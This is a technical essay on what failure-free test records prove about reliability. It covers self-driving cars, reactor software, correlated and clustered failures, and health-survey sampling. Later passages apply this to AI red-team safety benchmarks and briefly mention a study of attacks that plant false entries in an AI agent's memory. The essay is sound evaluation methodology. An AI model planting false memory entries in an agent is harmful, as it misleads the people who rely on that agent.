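For self-driving cars, the usual target is the safety record of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

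Even that test would be hard to pass, because cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death. If deaths do occur, assessors can estimate the rate directly, but this takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

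Commercial fleets accumulate miles much faster than a test fleet of 100 cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. At the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, that distance would result in about 1.4 deaths on average, with about a one in four chance of none. Having no deaths over those miles would therefore have been weak evidence about the fleet's death rate. Less severe crashes are far more common, so comparisons of injury rates become informative after far fewer miles.

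Whether the record was clean depends on what counts as a failure. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the human rate includes every road death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include such crashes for both Waymo and human drivers or exclude them for both.

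### From a failure rate to a prediction

The stopping rule that Littlewood and Wright prefer uses the chance that a system will handle its next N demands without failing. For a failure-free record, this chance has a simple formula. With a uniform prior, the probability density of the failure rate p after n passes is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. At any given p, the chance of passing the next N tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging this chance over the possible values of p gives

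P(next N pass) = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

When N equals n, the result is just over one half, so a system that has passed 3,000 tests has only about an even chance of passing the next 3,000. For a 99% chance of handling the next N demands without failure, the system must already have passed about 99N tests without failure.

For the reactor software, 4,602 passes would give a 90% chance of handling the next 500 demands without a failure and an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000. Littlewood and Wright warn that treating the bound as the true failure rate does not lead to a valid prediction. At a rate of exactly 0.001, for example, the chance of handling 1,000 demands would be only 37%. The 82% figure is higher because most of the posterior probability lies well below the bound.

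For continuous operation, the corresponding formula is t/(t + s), where t is the failure-free time so far and s is the time still to come. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for the 10-hour flight therefore requires 10¹⁰ failure-free hours, or 1.1 million years. Butler and Finelli obtained the same figure by a different method.

These predictions depend on the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very low failure rates, the chance of doubling a failure-free record is about 71% instead of 50%.

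A heavily used system can fail often even if its failure rate meets a demanding bound. Suppose an online service handles a billion requests a day, and its developers have run 30,000 independent, representative tests without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per request, which meets the strictest per-demand target in IEC 61508. At that rate, the service would still fail 100,000 times a day. It receives 30,000 requests about every 2.6 seconds, so under the uniform prior it has about an even chance of running for the next 2.6 seconds without a failure.

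The developers would need 3 billion passes to bring the bound down to one failure a day. The service would receive that many requests in three days, but someone or something would have to check every response. A person working without a break and taking ten seconds per response would need about 950 years.

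## Correlation between successive tests

The bounds so far assume that tests are independent. If failures come in bursts, a system that fails often can still produce a long failure-free record, because the whole record may fall between two bursts. Suppose a system fails on 1% of demands. If its failures were independent, its chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row would be less than one in a trillion. If they came in bursts averaging 100 demands, a burst would start only about once in 10,000 demands, and the chance of passing would be about 73%.

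### Why failures cluster

Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied clustering in two experimental programs that decide when to shut down a reactor. The programs read their inputs and calculate their outputs in repeated cycles. In one set of tests, where each cycle's inputs were random and unrelated to the previous cycle's, the lengths of the failure-free runs fitted a constant failure rate.

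Real sensor readings change gradually, so a second set of tests moved every input by a small random step each cycle. The average failure rate was very similar to that in the first set, but the chance of failure fell steeply with the time since the last failure. The probability that a failure-free run lasted exactly n cycles was roughly proportional to 1/nᵏ, with k between 1.2 and 1.8 for different faults. If k is 1.5, the chance of failure on the next cycle is about 1/(2n), which is 5% after 10 successes and 0.5% after 100. Once the inputs had wandered across their whole range, the chance levelled off well below the average failure rate.

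This happens because the inputs that trigger a fault are grouped together. Bishop mapped these inputs for 30 faults in the two programs and found that they always formed connected regions. One fault caused a failure on only 1 in 10,000 random inputs, but it depended on just one or two of the input variables, so once those had the wrong values, the program failed whatever the values of the others. When inputs change in small steps, they take a while to leave such a region, and just after leaving they are still close enough to re-enter it.

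Many of these faults were large ones that testers found during development, so they may not be typical of the faults left in finished software. Bishop argues that smaller faults should have similar shapes, because common mistakes, such as putting the boundary between two calculations in the wrong place, affect a continuous range of values.

Damaged memory also causes failures to cluster, so independently chosen inputs do not guarantee independent results. Bishop's first set of tests used unrelated random inputs, but about half of the faults did not have a constant chance of failing again after a failure. These faults corrupted variables that the program carried over to the next cycle.

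Difficult conditions can also persist. Salako and Zhao give the examples of an aircraft flying through rough weather and a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. The mistakes may come from different faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that programmers find some situations harder to handle than others, so a failure may be a sign that the system has entered a situation where its program has many faults.

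Testers can add to the clustering when they group tests by the function they exercise, or follow a failure with a series of related tests to find its cause. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill describe both practices in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*. They found that in two of the three applications they examined, the result of a run depended on the results of one or more earlier runs.

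### Resetting the system between demands

Resetting the software and its surroundings before each demand can remove the dependence between results. If the state after each reset is unrelated to earlier results, and testers draw the next demand at random, then everything that determines the next result is independent of the past, so the result is too. The state can vary randomly from one reset to the next, as long as each possible state is as likely after a failure as after a success.

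This is why each test of the UK EPR's protection system had to last until the digital filters had settled.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that testers do not strictly need to make every relevant variable independent. Only the variables that trigger the program's faults need to be independent, but nobody knows which those are until the faults are found.

Restarting a computer doesn't always erase every trace of the previous run. Ladkin and Littlewood report a colleague's observation that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, leaves part of its working memory uncleared when it starts and uses the leftover contents to help generate random numbers.

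Conditions outside the program can also persist from one test to the next. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but the program soon stopped working as intended when the assessors jammed the signal. Restarting that program during a GPS outage would not make the next test independent of the last, because the outage would affect both.

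Frequent resets can make tests less realistic. A telephone exchange that has run for months holds records of calls, bills and busy lines that a newly started one lacks. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that the best way to reach a realistic state may be to run the exchange under load for a while before each test. This is slow, so testers may prefer a few long runs to many short ones. But some missions may be much more prone to failure than others for reasons nobody has identified, and a few long runs could happen to include none of them.

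### A two-state model

In the simplest model of clustering, the chance that a test fails depends only on the result of the previous test. Chen and Mills (1996) proposed such a model in *A binary Markov process model for random testing* to replace the usual one, which treats tests as independent. They showed that testers cannot in general ignore correlation when estimating reliability.

Salako and Zhao use a version that Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters:

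- x is the failure rate.
- λ is the probability that a demand fails if the previous one failed.

These two determine the *onset probability* a, the probability that a demand fails if the previous one succeeded. A demand can fail in two ways, after a failure or after a success. The failure rate is the same at every step, so

x = xλ + (1 − x)a

Solving for a gives

a = (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)

When λ equals x, a also equals x and the tests are independent. When λ is larger than x, failures cluster in bursts that last 1/(1 − λ) demands on average. The correlation between successive results is (λ − x)/(1 − x), which is close to λ when failures are rare.

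To pass n tests, the system has to pass the first one and then avoid starting a burst on each of the others:

P(n passes) = (1 − x)(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹

In *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi derived the same expression from a similar model that also includes the time each run takes. They concluded that assuming independence gives optimistic results when failures cluster. Their comparison keeps the onset probability fixed. If it is 0.001, failures are 1,000 runs apart on average when runs are independent, but only about 101 runs apart when λ is 0.9, because each burst then contains about ten failures.

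Bounding the failure rate requires the opposite comparison, with x held fixed. Clustering then groups the same number of failures into fewer bursts, which makes a failure-free record more likely. Assuming independence is optimistic here too, because it leads the assessor to treat a failure-free record as stronger evidence of reliability than it is.

### How much of the bound survives

If x is small, the onset probability is about (1 − λ)x. The expected number of bursts in n tests is therefore about n(1 − λ)x, and the chance of avoiding them all is about e^(−n(1 − λ)x). For independent tests, the corresponding chance is about e^(−nx), so the effective number of tests is about n(1 − λ).

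This approximation slightly undercounts because the first test doesn't follow another test and so counts in full. A more accurate figure is 1 + (n − 1)(1 − λ), though the difference matters only when λ is very close to 1. For 3,000 tests without a failure, solving the exact expression gives these bounds:

| λ | Average length of a burst | Effective number of tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
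|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,500 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 300 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 32 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | Endless | 1 | 0.95 |

Moderate clustering has little effect on the bound, which only doubles even when half of all failures are immediately followed by another. But at λ = 0.99, an assessor would need about 300,000 tests to get back to a bound of 0.001.

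If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the other 2,999 provide no further evidence. The bound is 0.95 however many tests the system passes. Salako and Zhao show that a system with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 could have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

Negative correlation, where a failure makes another failure less likely, has almost no effect on these bounds. It requires λ to be below x, and when x is only 0.001, λ can't fall far enough to make a difference.

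Statisticians often correct for serial correlation differently, by calculating how much it increases the variance of the observed failure rate. For this model, this gives an effective number of tests of n(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.9, 3,000 tests would count as 158 instead of about 300, and the bound would be 0.019 instead of 0.01. The variance correction is stricter by a factor of 1 + λ, which approaches 2 as λ approaches 1.

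The two corrections differ because bursts vary in length. This variation makes the total number of failures less predictable, so it matters when an assessor estimates the failure rate by counting failures. It does not affect the chance of seeing no failures, which depends only on whether a burst starts. The variance correction is therefore safe but stricter than necessary for a failure-free record.

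Restarting the system can recover much of the lost evidence. If testers split n tests into m runs and each run starts in a fresh state typical of real use, the first test of every run counts in full. The effective number of tests is then about m + (n − m)(1 − λ). At λ = 0.99, the bound is 0.09 for a single run of 3,000 tests, 0.05 for 30 runs of 100, and 0.009 for 300 runs of ten.

### Why a failure-free record cannot reveal λ

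Using the table requires a value for λ, the probability that the test after a failure also fails. A record without failures can't provide this value because it doesn't show what happens after a failure.

Very different systems can have almost the same chance of passing. Consider three systems that all have an onset probability of 0.001:

- If the tests are independent, the failure rate is 0.001 and the chance of passing 3,000 tests is 4.97%.
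- If λ is 0.9, the failure rate is 0.0099 and the chance is 4.93%.
- If λ is 0.99, the failure rate is 0.091 and the chance is 4.5%.

The last system fails about 90 times as often as the first, but a failure-free record barely distinguishes them. Longer testing rules out smaller and smaller onset probabilities, but a high failure rate remains possible if λ is close enough to 1. Without an upper limit on λ, the 95% bound on the failure rate stays at 0.95.

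The usual statistical test for dependence has the same problem. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill sort successive pairs of results into four kinds (success then success, success then failure, and so on) and compare the number of each kind with the number expected if the results were independent. In a failure-free record of 3,000 tests, all 2,999 pairs are of the first kind. The expected number of every other kind is zero, so the test statistic, which divides by the expected numbers, is undefined.

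A few failures are not enough either. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill use the rule of thumb that each of the four expected numbers should be at least 5. A record of 3,000 tests would need about 123 failures to meet this rule, far more than any safety-critical system could have and still be approved.

Information about λ therefore has to come from elsewhere. Earlier versions of the system may have failed often enough to show how long its bursts last. Testers can also insert a fault on purpose. Bishop suggests doing this to predict the shape of a real fault in the same part of a program, and the same experiment could measure burst lengths. If the bursts lasted 20 demands on average, λ would be about 0.95. But an artificial fault may behave differently from one that every previous check missed. An assessor with only a rough idea of λ can express it as a prior, but then has to defend that prior.

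### A bound that holds for any dependence

The Klotz model may also be wrong. It assumes that a failure is as likely after 1,000 successes as after one, but in Bishop's experiment the chance of failure fell as successes accumulated. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model also cannot represent patterns over time, such as bad weather that is more likely in certain seasons or along certain flight paths.

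Part of the bound holds without any model of the dependence between tests. Let pᵢ be the probability that test i fails, given everything that happened before it. This probability can change from test to test and depend on the past in any way.

A series of bets shows what a failure-free record implies about these probabilities. A gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything on the system passing each test, at fair odds. If it passes test i, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1/(1 − pᵢ). If it fails, the gambler loses everything. The average multiplier is

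(1 − pᵢ) × 1/(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ × 0 = 1

The gambler therefore expects to finish with £1, however the probabilities depend on earlier events. If the system passes all n tests, the gambler finishes with

1/[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

The chance of finishing with £20 or more can be at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average would be above £1. Finishing with at least £20 means that the system has passed every test and that the product in the square brackets is 0.05 or less. Replacing 0.05 with any α gives the general result:

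P(no failures and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ α) ≤ α

This bounds the average of the pᵢ, because for a given average the product is largest when all the pᵢ are equal. If the average is 1 − α^(1/n) or more, the product is therefore at most α. An assessor who sees no failures can then claim, with confidence 1 − α, that the average was below 1 − α^(1/n). The formula is the same as for independent tests, so the limit for 3,000 tests at 95% confidence is again 0.000998.

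The same number now limits the average chance, over the tests that were run, that a failure would begin on each test, given that none had begun before. It no longer limits the failure rate. In the Klotz model, p₁ is x and the later pᵢ equal the onset probability a. At λ = 0.99, the failure rate could be as high as 0.09 after 3,000 passes, but the onset probability at that limit is only 0.00097.

The usefulness of the result depends on what "everything that has happened before" includes. This history can include earlier inputs, the state of the program's memory and the weather. If it also included the next demand, each pᵢ for a deterministic program would be either 0 or 1, and a failure-free record would show only that the program handles the demands already tested. A useful prediction requires some remaining uncertainty about the next demand, and that uncertainty must resemble the uncertainty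 in real use.

### When a bound on onset is enough

A limit on the onset probability is enough if only the first failure matters and if real use continues in the same way as the tests. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the first condition with a spacecraft. If each failure means one lost photograph, its operators need to know the average failure rate, because every failure in a burst costs them money. If a single failure could destroy the spacecraft, they need to know how often bursts start, because later failures in the burst would make no difference.

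Many controlled systems fall between these extremes. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues point out in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* that such systems can usually tolerate a short burst of software errors. A spacecraft's momentum may carry it through a brief series of wrong commands. The danger then depends on how long bursts last as well as how often they start. In *Dependability models for iterative software considering correlation between successive inputs*, Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1995) included this in a model of software that runs in repeated cycles, where several failures that are harmless on their own can together end a mission. A failure-free record gives no information about how long bursts last, so it can't support a claim that they will be short enough to survive.

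An assessor who wrongly assumes independence can still estimate the chance of a first failure nearly correctly. For example, the system with λ = 0.99 and a failure rate of about 0.09, the highest that 3,000 passes allow, has an onset probability of 0.00097. If it is working properly at the start of a mission of 100 demands, it has about a 9% chance of failing during the mission. An assessor who took 0.001 as the failure rate and treated the demands as independent would predict 9.5%. This assessor greatly underestimates the failure rate but also ignores the clustering of failures during the mission, and the two errors almost cancel.

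Correcting only one of these errors makes the prediction far worse. An assessor who used the true failure rate of 0.09 but still assumed independent demands would predict that the mission was almost certain to fail. Littlewood and Strigini say that ignoring correlation in testing makes the estimated failure rate too low, while ignoring it in use makes predictions of failure-free operation too pessimistic. Ignoring it in both can make the prediction either too optimistic or too pessimistic. Treating a whole mission, or a phase of one, as a single demand avoids the problem.

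The near-cancellation depends on the mission continuing from a successful run. If the spacecraft instead begins each mission in a fresh state, its first demand fails with probability x, which may be as high as 0.09, and its chance of failing at some point in the 100 demands rises from about 9% to 17%. One long test followed by many short missions is a poor combination, because the test includes only one fresh start.

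The bound also applies only to the conditions that the tests reached. In Bishop's analysis, inputs that change by an average of 10% of their range per cycle take about 100 cycles to wander across it, so they cross it about 30 times in 3,000 cycles. At 1% per cycle, one crossing takes about 10,000 cycles, so a run of 3,000 might never come near the region where the program fails. A system used in many places at once would soon receive inputs that the tests had missed. The equivalent for a self-driving car would be testing it for thousands of miles on one route in dry weather and then operating it all over a city in winter.

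The speed at which inputs change matters even if the tests cover the right range of inputs. If real inputs move twice as fast as test inputs, they enter failure regions about twice as often but cross them in half the time, as long as each step is small compared with the region. The onset probability therefore doubles while the failure rate stays the same. A limit of 0.001 on the onset probability from the slower tests would then correspond to about 0.002 in use. Bishop observes that software may therefore be more likely to fail just when people need it, because conditions are changing quickly then.

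## Tests that come in groups

Tests can be correlated even if none of them affects another. To get 3,000 tests of a language model, testers might write 30 templates and fill in each one 100 ways, or take 30 prompts and ask for 100 answers to each. The tests in a group share a source, so they tend to pass or fail together. Suppose a model fails every test from 1% of possible templates and passes all others. Its failure rate is 1%, but it has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, because the testers drew only 30 templates.

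### Intraclass correlation

Each group has its own failure rate θ, the chance that a test drawn from that group fails. The average of θ over all the groups in real use is the system's failure rate p. The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures how much θ varies from group to group:

ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

The denominator is the largest variance θ can have for a given p, which occurs when every group either always passes or always fails. So ρ is 0 if all groups have the same failure rate and 1 if the tests in a group always have the same result. ρ is also the ordinary correlation between the results of two tests from the same group.

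When failures are rare, ρ is approximately the chance that a test fails given that another test in its group has failed. The exact chance is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. If p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, one failure raises the chance of another in the same group to about 1 in 10, roughly a hundred times the overall rate.

Group rates can therefore differ widely even when ρ is small. *Understanding between-cluster variation in prevalence* (Chatfield and Farewell, 2021) gives an example from medical trials with an average rate of 10% and ρ = 0.04. If the group rates follow a beta distribution, the middle 95% of groups have rates from 2% to 25%.

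Grouping weakens the evidence only if the tested groups are a sample from a larger set. If real use involved just 30 templates and testers covered all of them in the same proportions, no templates would be left untested. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also makes the point that the need for a correction depends on how researchers drew the sample, not only on whether results within a group are correlated.

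The calculations below assume that testers draw groups at random from real use, and that the tests within a group are independent given the group's failure rate θ.

### The survey correction

Survey statisticians have long had to deal with groups. It is cheaper to interview ten people in each of 100 villages than one person in each of 1,000, but neighbours resemble one another. The standard correction comes from the variance of the number of failures. In a group of m tests, each result contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of tests adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The total is

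Var(failures in a group) = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* credits to the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing m by it gives the effective number of tests per group:

m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With groups of 100 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so each group counts as about 9.2 independent tests. No group, however large, can count as more than 1/ρ independent tests, which is 10 here. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for repeated answers from a language model.

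Like the variance correction for successive tests, this one describes the precision of a failure count. It does not determine the chance of seeing no failures. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that this chance can differ between systems with the same p and ρ, using an example about repeated attempts to solve tasks. The mathematics is the same for failures. Suppose two systems each have a failure rate of 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. In one, the group rates follow a beta distribution, and every group would eventually show a failure if testing went on long enough. In the other, 53% of groups fail 19% of the time, and the other 47% never fail.

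### The chance that every group passes

A group with failure rate θ passes all m of its tests with probability (1 − θ)ᵐ. Averaging over groups gives the chance that a randomly drawn group contains at least one failure. If we write this chance as pN, then k groups all pass with probability

(1 − pN)ᵏ ≈ e^(−kpN)

The probability that n independent tests all pass is about e^(−np). The k groups are therefore equivalent to kN independent tests, where N is the effective number of independent tests per group. N ranges from 1, when a group's tests always agree, to m, when they are independent.

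Calculating N requires the whole distribution of θ. The usual choice is a beta distribution. Saha and Miller, in *On Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, give the probability of any number of failures in a group under this model. For no failures, their formula reduces to a product of m factors, one for each r from 0 to m − 1:

P(group passes) = ∏ [1 − p/(1 + rρ/(1 − ρ))]

When p is small, this is about e^(−pN), with

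N = Σ 1/(1 + rρ/(1 − ρ))

where the sum also runs from r = 0 to m − 1. Each term is the value of one more test in a group that has already passed r. At ρ = 0.5 the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the tenth test in a group is worth a tenth of an independent test. At ρ = 0.1 the tenth test is still worth half of one, and the hundredth a twelfth. The value falls because each pass makes it more likely that the group is a safe one.

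The true distribution may not be a beta, so a cautious assessor wants the one that makes a failure-free record least informative. It follows from the identity

1 − (1 − θ)ᵐ = θ × [1 + (1 − θ) + (1 − θ)² + … + (1 − θ)ᵐ⁻¹]

The left side is the chance that a group contains a failure. N is therefore the average of the square bracket over all groups, with each group weighted by its failure rate. Under the same weights, the average of θ itself is p + ρ(1 − p), or about ρ, whatever the distribution. The bracket is a convex function of θ, so its average is lowest when θ is the same in every group that can fail. In this least favourable case, some groups never fail and all the others fail at a rate of about ρ, which gives

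N = (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵐ)/ρ

For large groups this is about 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a group that can fail has a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests, so further tests of that group add almost no information.

The survey correction gives an even lower number. The chance that a group contains a failure is the expected number of failures per group, mp, divided by the average number of failures in groups that have at least one. The survey correction instead divides mp by the design effect, which for rare failures is the average number of failures in the group that a randomly chosen failure belongs to. A randomly chosen failure is more likely to come from a group with many failures, so the design effect is too large a divisor and the correction underestimates how many groups would fail. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves the inequality for any pattern of dependence in which every pair of tests has the same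 correlation.

The survey correction is therefore safe for an assessor who knows ρ, provided the failure rate is small compared with ρ. In the example where the failure rate and ρ are both 0.1, the correction predicts that 65% of groups eventually fail, but only 53% do in the second system. Failure rates this high matter when there are few groups. With three groups of 100 tests and ρ = 0.1, the correction gives a 95% bound of 0.10, while the least favourable distribution gives 0.15.

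### Thirty groups of 100 tests

For 30 groups of 100 tests without a failure and ρ = 0.1, the different assumptions give these results:

| Assumption | Effective tests per group | Effective total | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests independent | 100 | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| Beta distribution | 22.9 | 687 | 0.004 |
| Least favourable distribution | 10.0 | 300 | 0.010 |
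| Survey correction | 9.2 | 275 | 0.011 |
| Each group counts once | 1 | 30 | 0.095 |

The last row requires no value for ρ. The first tests in each of the 30 groups are independent of one another, and all of them passed, which is enough to give the bound of 0.095. The other 2,970 passes can only strengthen the evidence, so the bound holds even if ρ is 1.

Adding groups lowers the bound much faster than enlarging them. Under the beta distribution, 60 groups of 100 tests, or 6,000 tests in total, would halve the bound. With only 30 groups, halving it would take about 1,380 tests per group, or about 41,000 in total.

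In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies these ideas to safety benchmarks, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the prompts are independent and a model handles all of them safely, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. If the prompts came in families of 25 with ρ = 0.1, the bound would be about 1.2% with a beta distribution and 1.9% with the survey correction. Kaur recommends the beta bound and regards the survey correction as a rough approximation here. But for a failure-free record, the beta bound is less cautious than the survey correction, so an assessor who uses it needs a reason to believe in that distribution.

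Correcting for grouped tests can change a study's conclusion. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), which concerns attacks that plant false entries in an AI agent's memory, recorded none of the events it was counting in 141 trials. Treating the trials as independent gave an upper limit of 2.7%, which earlier drafts presented as a gain in precision. But the trials came from only nine configurations, and counting each configuration once gave a limit of 29.9%. The study's plan required at least ten configurations and a limit of 20% or less. A tenth configuration with no events would have lowered the limit only to about 28%.

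The nine configurations also varied in size, from 1 trial to 30. Large groups contribute most of the pairs of trials within a group, so the survey correction needs an average group size that gives them more weight. This weighted average was 26.3 trials, compared with a simple average of 15.7. At ρ = 0.1, the 141 trials counted as 40 independent trials, and the upper limit was 8.8%. At ρ = 1, they counted as 5.4, and the limit was 41.7%, higher than the limit from counting each configuration once. The higher limit is unnecessarily strict if a configuration's size is unrelated to its failure rate. If the two are related, the average failure rate over configurations may differ from the average over trials, and the study uses 41.7% as a cautious limit on the average over trials.

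### Finding a value for ρ

A failure-free record can't supply ρ, because an estimate of ρ compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Nath, Saha and Wang (2022), in *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk*, give the standard formula:

ρ̂ = (B − W)/(B + (m − 1)W)

B is the variation between groups, and W is the variation within them. If every test passes, both are 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. Estimating the effective number directly has the same problem. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* divides p̂(1 − p̂) by the estimated variance of p̂, and both of these are also 0 when every test passes.

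More complicated statistical models can't solve this problem because, as with λ, the record fits very different systems equally well. In the example of 30 groups, it fits both a system with independent tests and a failure rate of 0.001, and a system with a failure rate of 0.004, ρ = 0.1 and a beta distribution.

Assessors can instead estimate ρ from milder failures, which are more common. In a safety test, these might be answers that give some of the forbidden information with warnings. Assessors can also use near misses if the oracle gives a score, such as how close a reactor came to a temperature limit. Earlier versions of the system may also provide an estimate, as they could for λ.

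All of these substitutes assume that rare failures cluster about as much as common ones, which can be wrong in either direction. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) studied a program that picks out names in text, using sentences from 946 documents. Drawing whole documents instead of single sentences reduced the effective number of sentences by a factor of 3.1 for the worst 20% of scores, 2.1 for the worst 10%, and 1.6 for the worst 5%. Here, an estimate of ρ from mild errors would have been too high for severe ones, and therefore safe. But in other cases mild failures might be scattered over all templates while a severe one affects every prompt from a single template, and the estimate would then be far too low.

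Chatfield and Farewell suggest a limit on ρ for medical studies. They look for the most spread-out distribution of group rates for a given average, and conclude that ρ will rarely exceed the average rate, or one third if that is smaller. If this held for rare failures, grouping would hardly matter. In the example of 30 groups of 100, it would raise the bound only from 0.001 to about 0.00105. But the rule is a judgement about what is typical of groups such as hospitals, which usually all have some patients with the outcome. It excludes systems that nearly always fail on a few groups and never on the others, as faulty software often does.

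### Clustered sampling in health surveys

Since the 1980s, health agencies have used *lot quality assurance sampling*, a method that began in factories. Inspectors take n items from a batch and reject the batch if d or more are defective. Failure-free testing is the case where d is 1.

Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, adapted the method to groups for a health programme in Rwanda. Each community health worker kept records on 40 to 60 households, and supervisors could revisit households to check whether an area's records were good enough. An area counted as poor if at least 25% of its records had errors, and as good if at most 5% did. The supervisors accepted a 10% risk of misclassifying either kind of area.

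If the households were independent, a sample of 20 would be enough, and the area would count as poor if three or more had errors. But visiting 20 scattered households takes a long time. It is easier to choose a few workers and check several households for each, although one worker's records are likely to be similarly careful or careless. With ρ = 0.1 and a beta distribution, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues found that these designs would keep both risks below 10%:

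| Workers | Households per worker | Total households |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 |

The last design is impossible because no worker has 68 households. At ρ = 0.2, two or three workers would not be enough however many households each had. In general, the number of workers must be at least ρ times the sample size that independent households would require.

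Under the least favourable distribution, failure-free tests need the same minimum number of groups, because each group counts as at most 1/ρ independent tests. Showing a failure rate below 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent tests, so at ρ = 0.1 it takes at least 300 groups, however large they are. Under the beta distribution, a failure-free test has no strict minimum number of groups, but the required group size soon becomes impractical as the number of groups falls.

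The cheapest design depends on how much a new group costs compared with another test in the same group. Minimising the cost per effective test under the survey correction gives a group size of

m = √[(cost of a new group/cost of one more test) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues compared two sets of costs at ρ = 0.1. At $500 per worker and $10 per household, the cheapest design was three workers with 15 households each. At $300 and $50, four workers with nine households each tied with five workers with six each. The formula gives about 21 and 7 households per worker, respectively, which is fairly close given that it allows fractions of workers and leaves out the pass mark.

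The designers had no good source for ρ. The national health survey did not cover the quality of health workers' records. One earlier study had found ρ = 0.28 for how well nurses communicated, and another a median of 0.2 for the quality of care in clinics, but neither was about record-keeping. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues therefore simulated designs meant for ρ = 0.1 with a true ρ of 0.2. With four workers and nine households each, the risk of passing a poor area rose from 8.9% to 13.7%. With nine workers and three households each, it rose only from 9.2% to 10.7%, although that design checks fewer households.

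The simulations also show that ρ is hard to estimate from a small survey of a good area. With a true ρ of 0.1, a 5% error rate, and four workers with nine households each, 27% of the surveys found no errors and so gave no estimate. Estimates from the rest averaged 0.036, about a third of the true value. An assessor who takes ρ from a few groups in an earlier test is therefore likely to underestimate it.

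### Two claims from the same answers

For language models, the most common kind of group is a set of answers to one prompt. Repeating a prompt samples the randomness in the answers, but not in which prompts users send.

Suppose a model gives 100 acceptable answers to each of 30 prompts. If the claim concerns only those prompts, such as a fixed list of dangerous requests, the prompts are not a sample and the ordinary bound applies. For a given average failure rate, the chance of passing every test is highest when all the prompts have the same rate. The assessor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the average failure rate on these prompts is below 0.001. One prompt could still have a failure rate of almost 3% if the model never failed on the other 29.

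If the claim covers all use, the 30 prompts are a sample and the bound depends on ρ. It is somewhere between 0.001 and 0.095, even though the answers are the same.

Published results do not always make clear which claim they support. Kaur discusses the Claude 2 model card, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a reference refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the developers sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and users receive individual answers. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 answers were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The card doesn't give enough information to narrow this range. Kaur found that none of nine such documents from leading developers reported how strongly the results within a group were correlated.

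Tests done by hand also come in groups. Kaur counts a hundred attacks by one expert as a single trial if each attack is based on the response to the last. A second independent trial would need a different person, or a fresh start that uses nothing learned from the first.

### Measured correlations in language models

Many evaluations still reported results without error bars when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended *clustered standard errors*. This method from the social sciences corrects for grouping by adding up the products of deviations for every pair of results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics questions into ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5, which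 implies a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.28 for groups of ten.

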